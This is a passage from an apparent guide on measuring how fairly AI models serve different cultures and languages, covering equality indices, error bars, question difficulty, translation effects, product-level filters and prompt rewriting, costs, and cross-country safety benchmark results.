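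Khanuja and colleagues concluded from the unchanging figures that no model had yet dealt with the disparity between languages. But no model could have lowered the figures noticeably, even if it handled Bodo or Santali well, because there were no tests in those languages. They acknowledge the problem in an appendix and recalculate the coefficient using only the languages with test data, which lowers the averages over the four tasks from about 0.77 to between 0.035 and 0.101. Both results are useful, since a missing test is itself a form of neglect, but an evaluator should report them separately, as the number of cultures without a test and the spread among those with one.

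### Weighting by demand

Khanuja and colleagues pair the Gini coefficient with a measure of how much benefit all speakers get, which they take from earlier work by Blasi and colleagues. Each language has a utility, its score divided by the best possible score (usually that of people), and a demand, which depends on its number of speakers n:

demand = n^τ / Σ n^τ.

The measure is the sum of demand times utility over all the languages. The exponent τ (tau) sets how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight. If τ is 1, every speaker counts equally, so in Khanuja and colleagues' data Hindi, with 691.6 million speakers, gets 44 per cent of the weight and Bodo, with 1.6 million, gets 0.1 per cent. If τ is 0, every language counts equally and each gets 4.3 per cent. Khanuja and colleagues use τ = 1 because they want to measure the benefit to people.

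Intermediate values are also possible. This table applies the weights to the six places. It uses the rough populations given earlier and does not divide by a human score, because the shared task has none.

| τ | GPT-4.1 | K-NLPers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (places count equally) | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| 1 (people count equally) | 62.5 | 55.7 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first at each of these settings, so the choice of τ here affects only the size of its lead. When two models swap ranks as τ rises from 0 to 1, their order depends on whether small groups should get more weight than their share of the population, and evaluators should say so when they report the results.

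### Accuracy and equality in 59 countries

Jian and colleagues applied several of these measures in their study of how well models imitate survey respondents, which used nine open models and the World Values Survey. They divided the respondents from 59 countries into 2,420 groups, such as women aged 25 to 44 in Peru. On each of 160 questions, they compared a model's probabilities with the real group's answers, much as Durmus and colleagues did for GlobalOpinionQA. The accuracy measure is

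accuracy = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The divergence is the square of the distance used in GlobalOpinionQA. On that dataset's question about democracy and the economy, the model's similarity was 0.55 to Americans and 0.22 to Russians. Using the divergence instead of the distance, still with logarithms to base 2, would give 0.79 and 0.40. The ratio of the lower similarity to the higher would rise from 0.41 to 0.50, although the answers are the same. Equity figures from studies with different accuracy measures are therefore not comparable.

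Jian and colleagues average accuracy over topics and groups to get one figure per country. They then calculate four indices of equality: the gap, the ratio of worst to best, the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient. They report that the four indices largely agree, and they use the coefficient of variation in their main text. Results for four of the nine models show where the indices agree and where they differ.

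| Model | Mean accuracy | Gap | Ratio | Coefficient of variation | Gini | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.140 | 0.826 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.113 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.096 | 0.865 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.101 | 0.848 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.122 | 0.819 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.147 |

GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy of the nine models but ranked only seventh for equality by coefficient of variation and had the largest gap. ChatGLM3-6B was the most equal by all four indices. A higher average therefore need not bring more equality. The same was true in a second survey with 20 countries, where GLM-4-9B again had the highest average but Mistral-7B had the lowest coefficient of variation. Qwen2.5-72B was both below average on accuracy and the least equal by coefficient of variation, so accuracy and equality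 do not necessarily conflict.

The last column is a composite score, which Jian and colleagues introduced because a uniformly poor model can look equal:

composite = √((1 − mean accuracy) × coefficient of variation).

Lower composite scores are better. Unlike Sen's index, the composite is 0 whenever the coefficient of variation is 0, regardless of accuracy, so a model with an accuracy of 0.3 in every country would get a perfect score.

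The composite ranks ChatGLM3-6B first, which is questionable even for these nine models. A model's gap and ratio together determine its best and worst country scores. The lowest country accuracy is about 0.66 for GLM-4-9B and about 0.62 for ChatGLM3-6B. Choosing ChatGLM3-6B because it is more equal would lower both the average accuracy and the accuracy for the worst-served country, with no clear benefit to anyone.

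Most of the models were more accurate for richer and technologically more advanced countries. Accuracy also rose with the quality of government, but Jian and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors is the cause. One of their examples suggests how the pattern arises. Over 95 per cent of Iraqis and about 60 per cent of Americans say they trust their family completely, but GLM-4-9B predicted around 40 per cent for both. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every country will be most accurate for the countries whose real answers are closest to it. On more than half of the questions, GLM-4-9B's imitation of Iraqis was closer to the answers of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis.

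Attempts to improve the models had very different effects on the worst-served countries. When the prompt included the same group's answers to three related questions, chosen by matching words, GLM-4-9B's average rose from 0.739 to 0.768. Its worst country rose from about 0.66 to 0.71 while its best stayed at about 0.80, so the gap between them narrowed. When Qwen2.5-7B first elaborated on the question and software then searched for related ones, its average rose from 0.539 to 0.573, but the gap grew from 0.102 to 0.149 and the worst country stayed at about 0.50. Asking in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish instead of English also raised most averages, but for four of the eight models tested, the gains went mainly to some language groups, which shifted the inequality between groups rather than reducing it.

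These models are old and mostly small, and imitating survey respondents is an unusual task, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026. The study is still a good demonstration that each figure needs to be read alongside the others.

### What counts as equitable

The measures so far are mostly based on the assumption that equity means similar scores, but researchers have at least four different targets in mind.

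Equal accuracy is the most common standard of equity. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance across languages in a model's loss, a measure of its error. The argument for this standard is that people should not get worse service because of their language or country, especially from a government or school. Its weakness is levelling down, since a developer can meet it by making the model worse for the groups it serves best. Equal accuracy may also be out of reach for years in languages with little written text, and a developer who waited for it would withhold a useful product from speakers of other languages.

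When a prompt names no culture, one possible target is for the model to mention each culture equally often. The DiSCo study by Arora and colleagues uses this target for its 12 cultures. It avoids treating one culture as normal and the rest as exceptions, but the result depends on how the designer divides the world into cultures. The 12 cultures include both Indonesia and West Java, which is part of Indonesia, so Indonesians get two shares. Greece gets the same share as China despite its much smaller population.

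Shares in proportion to population avoid this, because splitting a country in two doesn't change its total. They also give each person equal weight, whereas the previous target gives each culture equal weight. The choice between them is unsettled. *UniMax* (2023), which presents a method for deciding how much text in each language to train a model on, argues that a nearly even split between languages is more equitable. But it also questions whether language is the right unit, and suggests a measure based on numbers of people as an alternative. A drawback of strict proportion is that a model would almost never mention Iceland, even to Icelanders who asked in Icelandic without naming the country.

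The fourth target is a minimum for all. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) takes it from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. The simplest version of the rule is to choose the model with the highest worst-group score. This doesn't reward levelling down, because lowering the top scores cannot raise the lowest one. But the rule can lead to large losses for other groups. It selects K-NLPers over GPT-4.1 because K-NLPers scores 5.2 points higher in Morocco, even though it scores 11.4 points lower in Egypt, which has three times as many people.

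A milder version uses a fixed floor. The evaluator decides what score makes the system good enough to use, then counts the places that reach it. With a floor of 50 per cent, GPT-4.1 and K-NLPers each pass in three of six places, but both pass only in Egypt and France. The evaluator should set the floor before seeing the scores and base it on the system's purpose. For a clinic, it could be the accuracy below which the clinic would do better without the system.

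For accuracy, a minimum for all groups is the best starting target, because it is the only one of the four targets that a developer cannot meet by making good service worse or by neglecting small groups. Shares of mentions suit tests of defaults, but only when several answers are valid, which rules out questions such as what a country's emergency number is.

### Which figures to report together

No single figure is enough, but a reader can't use a dozen either. A short set covers most purposes.

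| Figure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The score for each culture, with the number of questions | Who is ahead and who is behind |
| Plain mean and population-weighted mean | The level, counting cultures equally and people equally |
| Worst-group score, with the name of the group | The minimum that everyone gets |
| Gap in points, with the error rates at both ends | The size of the inequality, in accuracy and in errors |
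| Gini coefficient or coefficient of variation | The spread over all the cultures, useful when there are many |
| Number of intended cultures without a test | What the other figures leave out |

Each figure also needs a margin of error, especially the worst-group score, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If someone needs to rank many models, a composite such as Sen's index can go at the end, alongside its formula.

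For GPT-4.1, the summary could read: "The model answered 53.6 per cent of the questions correctly on average across six places, or 62.5 per cent when weighted by population. It did worst in Morocco (31.2 per cent) and best in France (78.6 per cent), a gap of 47.4 points." When a new version appears, the evaluator should also report the change for each place, so that readers can tell whether a narrower gap reflects a higher score in Morocco or a lower one in France.

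## Checking that a gap between cultures is real and finding its cause

GPT-4.1's 47.4-point gap between France and Morocco has several possible causes. The model may know less about Morocco, the Moroccan questions may be harder, or the model may read Moroccan Arabic badly. Leaked or filtered questions can also create or hide a gap. Chance alone may explain a smaller gap, so an evaluator should check for that first.

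### Sampling error

Any test contains only some of the questions it could have asked, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the size of this error. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

and the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95 per cent of the time.

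The scores that Ousidhoum and colleagues report for the places they added are multiples of 0.2 points, which fits BLEnD's usual 500 questions per place. For Morocco, K-NLPers scored 36.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 31.2. With 500 questions, the standard errors are 2.152 and 2.072 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2.152² + 2.072²) = 2.987 points, and the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 2.987 = 5.9 points. K-NLPers' lead of 5.2 points is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance. This lead is the only reason K-NLPers has the better worst-group score over the six places compared earlier.

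This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different tests. But both systems answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question is more precise. Suppose the results overlapped like this.

| | GPT-4.1 right | GPT-4.1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| K-NLPers right | 110 | 72 |
| K-NLPers wrong | 46 | 272 |

The 382 questions on which the systems did equally well or badly say nothing about which is better. Only the other 118 matter, and the standard error of the difference is

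√( 72 + 46 − (72 − 46)² / 500 ) / 500 = 0.0216.

The margin is now 4.2 points, which is smaller than the 5.2-point lead. This method helps more when the two systems agree more about which questions are easy. Overall percentages don't show this agreement, so evaluators should publish the result for every question.

Standard errors also need correcting when questions are related. BLEnD repeats the same 500 questions for each country, and a model that misunderstands one of them may fail it everywhere, so an average over 18 places rests on far fewer than 9,000 independent questions. For a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, Miller reports a standard error of 0.86 points when every version is treated as independent and 1.62 when the versions of each problem are grouped. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language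 Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculations.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the random variation that the survey studies found in models' replies. In an example from Miller, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds error.

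### How chance widens the largest gap

The gap between the best and worst countries needs its own check, because an evaluator picks them after seeing the scores. If a model's true score were 60 per cent in every country, its measured scores would still fall above and below 60 by chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest would grow with the number of countries.

| Countries | Expected gap, 500 questions each | Expected gap, 100 questions each |
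|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.6 | 12.4 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 10.2 | 22.7 |

These figures assume independent errors. GPT-4.1's gap of 47.4 points across six places is far too large to be chance, but a 15-point gap among 30 countries with 100 questions each would not be evidence of a real difference. To check a gap, an evaluator can simulate the test a few thousand times with the same true score for every place and count how often the simulated gap is at least as large as the observed one.

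The lowest-scoring country's score is probably low partly by chance, so it will tend to rise on new questions even if nobody changes the model. A developer who tries to improve the model for that country should therefore measure the improvement on questions that weren't used to identify it as the worst.

Comparing every pair of countries causes a similar problem. Thirty countries make 435 pairs, and with a 5 per cent significance threshold, about 22 pairs would look different by chance even if there were no real differences. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Claims that one model was better than another held up only when the analysis both compared the models question by question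 and corrected for the number of pairs.

### Whether the questions are equally hard

A gap can be far outside its margin of error and still come from the test. Suppose one region has two breakfasts and another has ten, all equally popular within their region. Five people in each region name one breakfast apiece, and the test accepts only those answers. A sixth resident who knows what people there eat would give an accepted answer 97 per cent of the time in the first region (1 − 0.5⁵) and 41 per cent of the time in the second (1 − 0.9⁵).

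The remedy, as for the shared task earlier, is to have residents from outside the panels take the test in the same language as the model and to grade them with the same software. The result might look like this, with invented scores for the residents.

| | France | Morocco | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New residents | 85.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 31.2 | 47.4 |
| Model's shortfall | 6.4 | 18.8 | 12.4 |

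In this case the model would still serve Moroccans worse, but about three quarters of the original gap would come from the questions and answers. A model can exceed the residents' score, often called a human ceiling, by always giving the most popular answer, which few individuals do. One resident may also be unusual, so testing ten is much better than testing one. An evaluator who can't afford new respondents can grade each original respondent against the other four, though four people produce a shorter list of answers, which will make the score a little too low.

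Few studies measure such a ceiling for each culture. Miao and colleagues report human accuracy by cultural background in their test of hints about the user's country. Most groups scored between 80 and 90 per cent. People from China, South Korea and Japan scored particularly well, possibly because the hints in their conversations were easier to spot. If so, a model's higher score for Japan would partly reflect easier conversations. The researchers also removed participants who got most answers wrong, which raises the ceiling. For their test of who a norm applies to, Liang and colleagues used two trained annotators with a background in cross-cultural research. Such a comparison shows how well specialists do on the task as a whole, but not whether the items about one country are harder for the people who live there.

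Psychometricians look for test questions that work differently for different groups by comparing people from each group who have the same total score. If one group still does much worse on a question, they call this differential item functioning. An evaluator can borrow the idea by treating models as the test-takers and the French and Moroccan versions of each question as the groups. Suppose the models' total scores for Morocco predict that 12 of 30 will get the question about dinner time right, but only one does. A Moroccan reader should then check that question, because the list of accepted answers may lack a common time or spelling, or the models may share a real gap in knowledge.

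This method finds only the questions that stand out from the rest. If every Moroccan question were harder by the same amount, the difference would show up only in the total scores and the method would flag nothing, so it cannot replace the residents.

### Language skill and local knowledge

When the questions are in English, GPT-4.1's gap between France and Morocco shrinks by about half, to 24.0 points, because English raises the Moroccan score and lowers the French one. Myung and colleagues saw a similar split in the original BLEnD study, where models did better in the local language for cultures with well-resourced languages, such as Spanish and Chinese, and better in English for cultures with less-resourced languages, such as Amharic and Azerbaijani.

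One explanation is that two effects work against each other. A model may understand English better but recall local facts more easily in the language where it learned them. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects across 79 models and 13 languages. They used 2,058 general questions that require no local knowledge and 73 to 1,000 culture-specific questions per language, mostly from local exams. They asked both kinds in English and in the local language.

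They converted the results with the Rasch model, which gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent. On this scale a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which doubles the errors, counts for more than a fall from 55 to 50. Each model gets a separate ability for each kind of question in each language, but a question keeps one difficulty in both languages, so difficulty cancels when one ability is subtracted from the other.

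The following abilities are invented. The percentages are the chances of a right answer on a question with a difficulty of 0.

| | English | Local language | Local minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1.4 (80%) | 0.6 (65%) | −0.8 |
| Culture-specific questions | 0.4 (60%) | 0.2 (55%) | −0.2 |

On general questions, the model's ability is 0.8 lower in the local language than in English. If language skill were all that mattered, ability on culture-specific questions would fall by the same amount, from 0.4 to −0.4, or 40 per cent. It actually falls by only 0.2, to 55 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between these two changes, −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6, the knowledge gap, and they interpret a positive value as easier access to local knowledge through the local language. English is still the better choice for this model's users, since the model scores 60 per cent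 on culture-specific questions in English and 55 per cent in the local language.

In the study's main results, the gap on general questions favoured English for every model and language, and averaged −0.79. A gap of that size lowers a 70 per cent chance of a right answer to about 51 per cent. The average gap was −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali, and −0.54 for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. Results on culture-specific questions were mixed, with the local language ahead on average for Chinese (0.48) and French (0.42). The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98 per cent of model-language pairs and showed no clear trend with the amount of text available in a language.

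The four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually answered culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English. Switching from English lowers these models' performance less, so the drop no longer hides the benefit of asking in the local language.

### Whether translation changes the difficulty

All of this assumes that a question is equally hard in both languages. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the English translations of the culture-specific questions and kept only those with the top rating. The share of translations with serious errors ranged from none in Telugu to 7 per cent in Nepali. But a faithful translation can still be harder than the original. For example, a Greek exam question may use a phrase that appears word for word in Greek textbooks, and no English translation will match that wording.

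The direction of translation makes this more serious. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, while the culture-specific questions were translated from the local language into English. Suppose translation always makes a question harder by an amount t. The general gap then looks worse for the local language by t, and the culture-specific gap looks better for it by t, which adds 2t to the knowledge gap. The average knowledge gap over the 13 languages was about 0.75, so a t of 0.375 would produce all of it without any advantage in knowledge. A t of that size would lower accuracy from 70 to 62 per cent, which is a plausible effect of translation.

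The knowledge gap in Chinese was 0.70 larger for Chinese models than for other models, and the gap in Arabic was 0.60 larger for the two models from the United Arab Emirates. These differences are harder to explain by a translation penalty, because a penalty that affected all models equally would cancel out in the comparisons. I trust these comparisons more than the 98 per cent figure, though they rest on few models.

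An evaluator can test the assumption by translating local questions into English and back, then comparing scores on the original and twice-translated versions in the same language. The evaluator can also add general questions from the same local exams, so that both kinds of question start in the local language. If the knowledge gap stays the same size, translation did not cause it.

Even a genuine knowledge gap only compares a model's results under two ways of asking, and doesn't measure how much the model knows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models often do badly in a local language because their language skill is poor, even though they have most of the cultural knowledge. But a model that answered 20 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 25 per cent in Nepali would have a positive knowledge gap while knowing very little about Nepal.

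A translated general test is no substitute for local questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The test that agreed best with translated MMLU, one based on school or professional exams, put roughly 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order. A test of facts about Sweden did so for about three in four. Given model size and skill in Swedish, the translated scores did not significantly improve predictions of which models knew those facts. The Swedish test was the only one with open-ended questions, so its format may account for some of the lower agreement.

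### Names and wording that look like cultural knowledge

Stories and other long answers may score high for little more than their local names. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, all about people in 18 occupations. Software searched the stories and news reports for cultural markers such as "Quartier Latin" or the Moon Festival. A model then rated each marker's relevance to each of the three cultures on a scale from 1 to 7.

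The markers always scored highest for the culture linked to the language of the text. The lead over the other two cultures ranged from 2.4 points for English stories to 4.8 for French news. This looks like good evidence that models adapt their writing. Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess the original language from a marker alone.

| What the classifier received | Correct guesses |
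|---|---|
| The original marker | 99.1% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% |
| The translation with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The first figure is unsurprising, since a classifier can recognize Chinese by its characters. After translation and masking, about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained. The drop shows that much of what distinguished the texts was wording and names, which a model can supply without understanding anything about the place. The remaining third doesn't measure true cultural content, because masking a festival's name removes cultural content along with the clue.

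The evidence is narrow because only 6.6 per cent of the stories and news reports contained a usable marker, and the researchers translated markers one at a time instead of whole texts. Human and automated ratings of relevance were within two points of each other 64 per cent of the time, which is loose agreement on a seven-point scale.

Masking also works better in some languages than in others. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues deleted names and directly gendered words, then had a classifier predict whether the main character was male or female. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score on stories fell from 0.999 to 0.634 in English and from 0.994 to 0.674 in Chinese. In French it fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, because French adjectives and participles still reveal gender. An evaluator who masks the same kinds of words in every language could mistake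 this difference in grammar for a difference between cultures.

The retailer can run a simpler check on its gift notes by adding a Bengali name and the word "Kolkata" to a bland note and grading it again. If the score rises much, the grader is rewarding these labels.

### Choosing a remedy

Reading a sample of wrong answers often narrows down the cause. When Myung and colleagues did this for GPT-4, they judged 48 per cent of the sampled answers about Ethiopia stereotypical. For West Java, the model answered many food questions with seblak, a well-known local dish. For North Korea, many answers were written from a South Korean point of view, and 18 per cent used words found only in the South. The model already writes Korean well, so fixing this would take information about the North, not more training in Korean.

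| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is no larger than in simulations with equal true scores | Ask more questions, and leave the model alone |
| Unsettled answers or harder questions | New residents also score low | Recruit more respondents, replace the worst questions, and report the model's shortfall from residents |
| A faulty answer list | A few questions stand out, and local readers accept the rejected replies | Add the missing answers and spellings, then grade again |
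| Weak language skill | The model also loses points on general questions in that language | Train on more text in the language, or translate questions into a stronger one if tests show that this helps |
| Missing local knowledge | Residents do well, and the model fails in both languages | Add local sources to the training data, or let the model look facts up |
| Reward for surface cues | Scores rise when someone adds local names to a bland text | Change the rubric and have local readers grade a sample |

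Training a model in a language does not always give it local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues examined five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered culture-specific questions better in their own language than in English. Compared with general models in the same language, the Greek and Polish models had a larger knowledge gap, while the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. A developer who adapts a model to Moroccan Arabic should therefore retest it on both general and Moroccan questions, in both languages, to see which of the two problems the training reduced.

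## Testing the service that users receive

The hidden instructions, filters and other parts that a developer adds around a model can also treat cultures differently, so even a faultless test of the model alone may not show how well the product serves people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on its claude.ai website.

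Filters can directly affect test results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of an earlier version in which filters refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a filter misreads harmless questions in Bengali more often than in English, Bengali speakers will get the weaker model more often, and testing Fable alone won't detect this difference.

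Users also bring their own tasks, which a translated test can miss. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a health test translated from English may contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India. A model could score well in Hindi on questions that few Indian patients would ask.

The simplest check is to ask the model alone and the finished product the same questions, then compare their scores for each culture. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance on weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing the two separately. Without separate tests, a developer can't tell whether to fix the model or the rest of the product.

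### Stereotypes that the product adds

Many commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite requests before producing an image. The model expands a request such as "a living room in Finland" into a longer description, and users usually can't see the new text or turn off the rewriting. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audits this rewriting in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4.

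The WORLDVIEW benchmark starts from 280 everyday scenes described in English without naming a country. Each scene also has 31 versions that name a place and use a language spoken there, which makes 8,960 prompts in total. The first measure, markedness, is 1 minus the similarity in meaning between a scene's rewritten prompt that names a place and the one that doesn't. The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. In DALL-E 3, markedness reached 0.47 for Finnish prompts that named Finland.

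Language probably explains part of this, because the American prompts and the baseline are both in English. But it can't explain all of it, since Germany scored lower than Australia even though its prompts were in German and Australia's were in English. High markedness is also not a fault in itself, because a Finnish living room may well look different from an American one.

The second measure, flattening, comes closer to measuring a fault. It is the average of the share of vocabulary added by the rewriting that is distinctive of the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For example, shares of 20 and 90 per cent would give a flattening of 0.55, the figure GPT-Image reached for Finland in Swedish. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest because a few words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" turned up in prompts on almost any subject.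 Prompts for Finland included winter scenery even when they were about advertising and politics, and prompts for Egypt included pyramids and hieroglyphs.

To test whether the image model would have drawn these details without the rewriting, Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image's original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that do no rewriting, and had a third model describe the pictures. Kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones for Britain became distinctive only with the rewritten prompts. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with one image model and from 0.85 to 0.98 with the other. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, although the rewriting added marigolds.

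This is good evidence that the rewriting step causes stereotypes, though the main experiment covers only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with a smaller one on Switzerland. The study also used other developers' image models, so it doesn't measure how much of the effect remains in GPT-Image's own pictures. A neutral rewriting of the same length would have been a useful control, since any longer description gives an image model more to draw. An evaluator can use the same design on a chat assistant by switching one component, such as web search, on and off while keeping everything else fixed.

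### The cost of a correct answer

Two users can pay very different prices for equally accurate answers. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for the income per person of 148 countries in 112 currencies. The score is 100 minus the average percentage error, with any error above 100 per cent counted as 100. The large models scored 75 in US dollars and averaged about 21 in other currencies.

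The large models scored 43 on the currencies of high-income countries, which Bui and colleagues call "34% better" than on those of low-income countries. The low-income score would be 9 if they mean 34 points, or 32 if they mean a relative difference of 34%. The overall average of 21 fits the first reading much better.

Asking the large models to explain their answer first removed the gap. They usually recalled the figure in dollars and then converted it. But the replies were longer, and at one provider's prices they cost about four times as much as direct answers (302 per cent more, though one passage puts the total at 300 per cent, or three times as much). For weights and distances, the extra cost was 185 to 210 per cent. Even when small models reasoned first, they remained much less accurate in other currencies than in dollars.

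The four-to-one ratio uses a direct answer as its baseline, but many current products reason before answering everyone. Such a product would also produce more text for dollar questions, so the gap between users should be smaller than four to one. A person using a free chat service would wait longer but pay nothing extra, while a company in Eritrea that pays by the amount of text would get a higher bill.

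A suitable measure is

cost per correct answer = average cost per question / share of correct answers.

A product might be right 80 per cent of the time in two locales but cost 1 cent per question in one and 3 cents in the other. A correct answer would then cost 1.25 cents in the first and 3.75 cents in the second, but an accuracy table would show no difference. Dividing the waiting time per question by accuracy similarly gives the waiting time per correct answer.

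### Safe refusals and failures to understand

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 disguised harmful requests and 100 cultural scenarios for each of ten countries, 5,500 cases in all. The harmful requests use local details, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that Korean tenants pay. The scenarios hide a taboo inside an ordinary task. In France, for example, chrysanthemums signify death, so a good assistant should object if a user plans to give them as a thank-you present.

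The researchers tested ten leading general models and 27 models built for particular countries. The table gives averages for the ten general models in six of the countries.

| Country and language | Harmful requests that succeeded | Taboos the model pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 34.5% | 69.5% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 38.7% | 52.9% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 39.1% | 38.5% |
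| India, Hindi | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| South Korea, Korean | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| UAE, Arabic | 57.0% | 44.1% |

American users get the best service on both counts, but the gaps between countries need careful interpretation. The researchers made a separate set of attacks for each country and kept those that had worked on three other models, so the Emirati set may be harder than the rest. They also tested each country in only one language. The model judge agreed with people on 83 per cent of the harmful requests and 88 per cent of the scenarios in seven countries, but nobody checked it in Türkiye, where the models did second worst on taboos.

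Resisting attacks and identifying taboos are different skills. Grok 4.20 complied with 31 per cent of the harmful requests, fewer than the average model, yet identified only 25 per cent of the taboos. Models also identified far fewer taboos when they were part of a larger task (49.9 per cent) than in short, direct questions (83.2 per cent). Choi and colleagues therefore want the two results reported separately.

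The country-specific models show that a low rate of successful attacks can be misleading, because it may reflect a failure to address the request rather than a refusal. Every reply to a harmful request is classified as a successful attack, a refusal, or an irrelevant or incoherent reply. Among the 27 local models, those with a smaller share of successful attacks tended to have a larger share of irrelevant or incoherent replies (correlation of −0.81).

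Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because each reply belongs to only one group, so a count of models is more convincing. Fewer than 35 per cent of attacks succeeded against seven local models, and four of them produced irrelevant replies more often than proper refusals. Only 8 per cent succeeded against CroissantLLM, a French and English model, but it also scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. Others among the 27 models did refuse properly.

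Suppose two models each comply with 8 of 100 harmful requests. The first refuses 90 and misunderstands 2, while the second refuses 12 and misunderstands 80. The first therefore complied with 8 of the 98 requests it understood, or 8 per cent, and the second with 8 of 20, or 40 per cent. The second model could become dangerous as soon as its developer improves how well it understands the language.

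Refusing harmless requests is also a failure of service, and detecting it requires harmless prompts, such as WORLDVIEW's everyday scenes. Even after repeated attempts, DALL-E 3 blocked 152 of the 8,960 prompts and GPT-Image blocked 105, while Imagen blocked none. The blocked prompts were disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries.

### What happens to users

There is much less evidence from users. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six Western European countries about using assistants for emotional support. Between 20 and 59 per cent had done so, depending on the country, and people in the two English-speaking countries viewed it more positively. The assistants may work better in English, or the British and Americans may be more open to the idea. A survey of opinions can't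 distinguish between these explanations. This one also covered only rich countries.

Studies that cover more countries often include very few people from each. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users to rate the assistants they use and reached 37 countries, but it recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, and only 180 people completed every section, about five per country. Usage records are larger, but they can leave out dissatisfied users. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) uses 2024 data from a major chatbot available in more than 200 countries, but it includes only people who came back at least five times, so it misses anyone who gave up sooner because the answers were useless in their language.

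Experiments can avoid some of these problems. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), whose first study had 1,100 participants, found that making a chatbot more humanlike affected engagement and trust differently around the world. Trust is a doubtful measure of service, though, since people can trust a wrong answer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) is closer to what an evaluator needs, because people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each group, each completed four tasks with an assistant. It concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones, so tests with invented users, such as the health questions in CCBench, may also be unreliable. All the study's participants were proficient in English, so the results exclude the people whom assistants probably serve worst.

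None of these studies establishes whether one assistant helps people equally in many countries and in their own languages. The retailer could measure this on a small scale by randomly giving half its customers in each state the assistant and the other half the ordinary search page. Suppose 80 per cent of customers in West Bengal find a suitable gift with the assistant and 60 per cent find one without it, while in Gujarat 75 per cent find one with it and 70 per cent without it. The success rates with the assistant are nearly equal, but the assistant adds 20 percentage points in West Bengal and 5 in Gujarat.

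### What developers and governments do with the results

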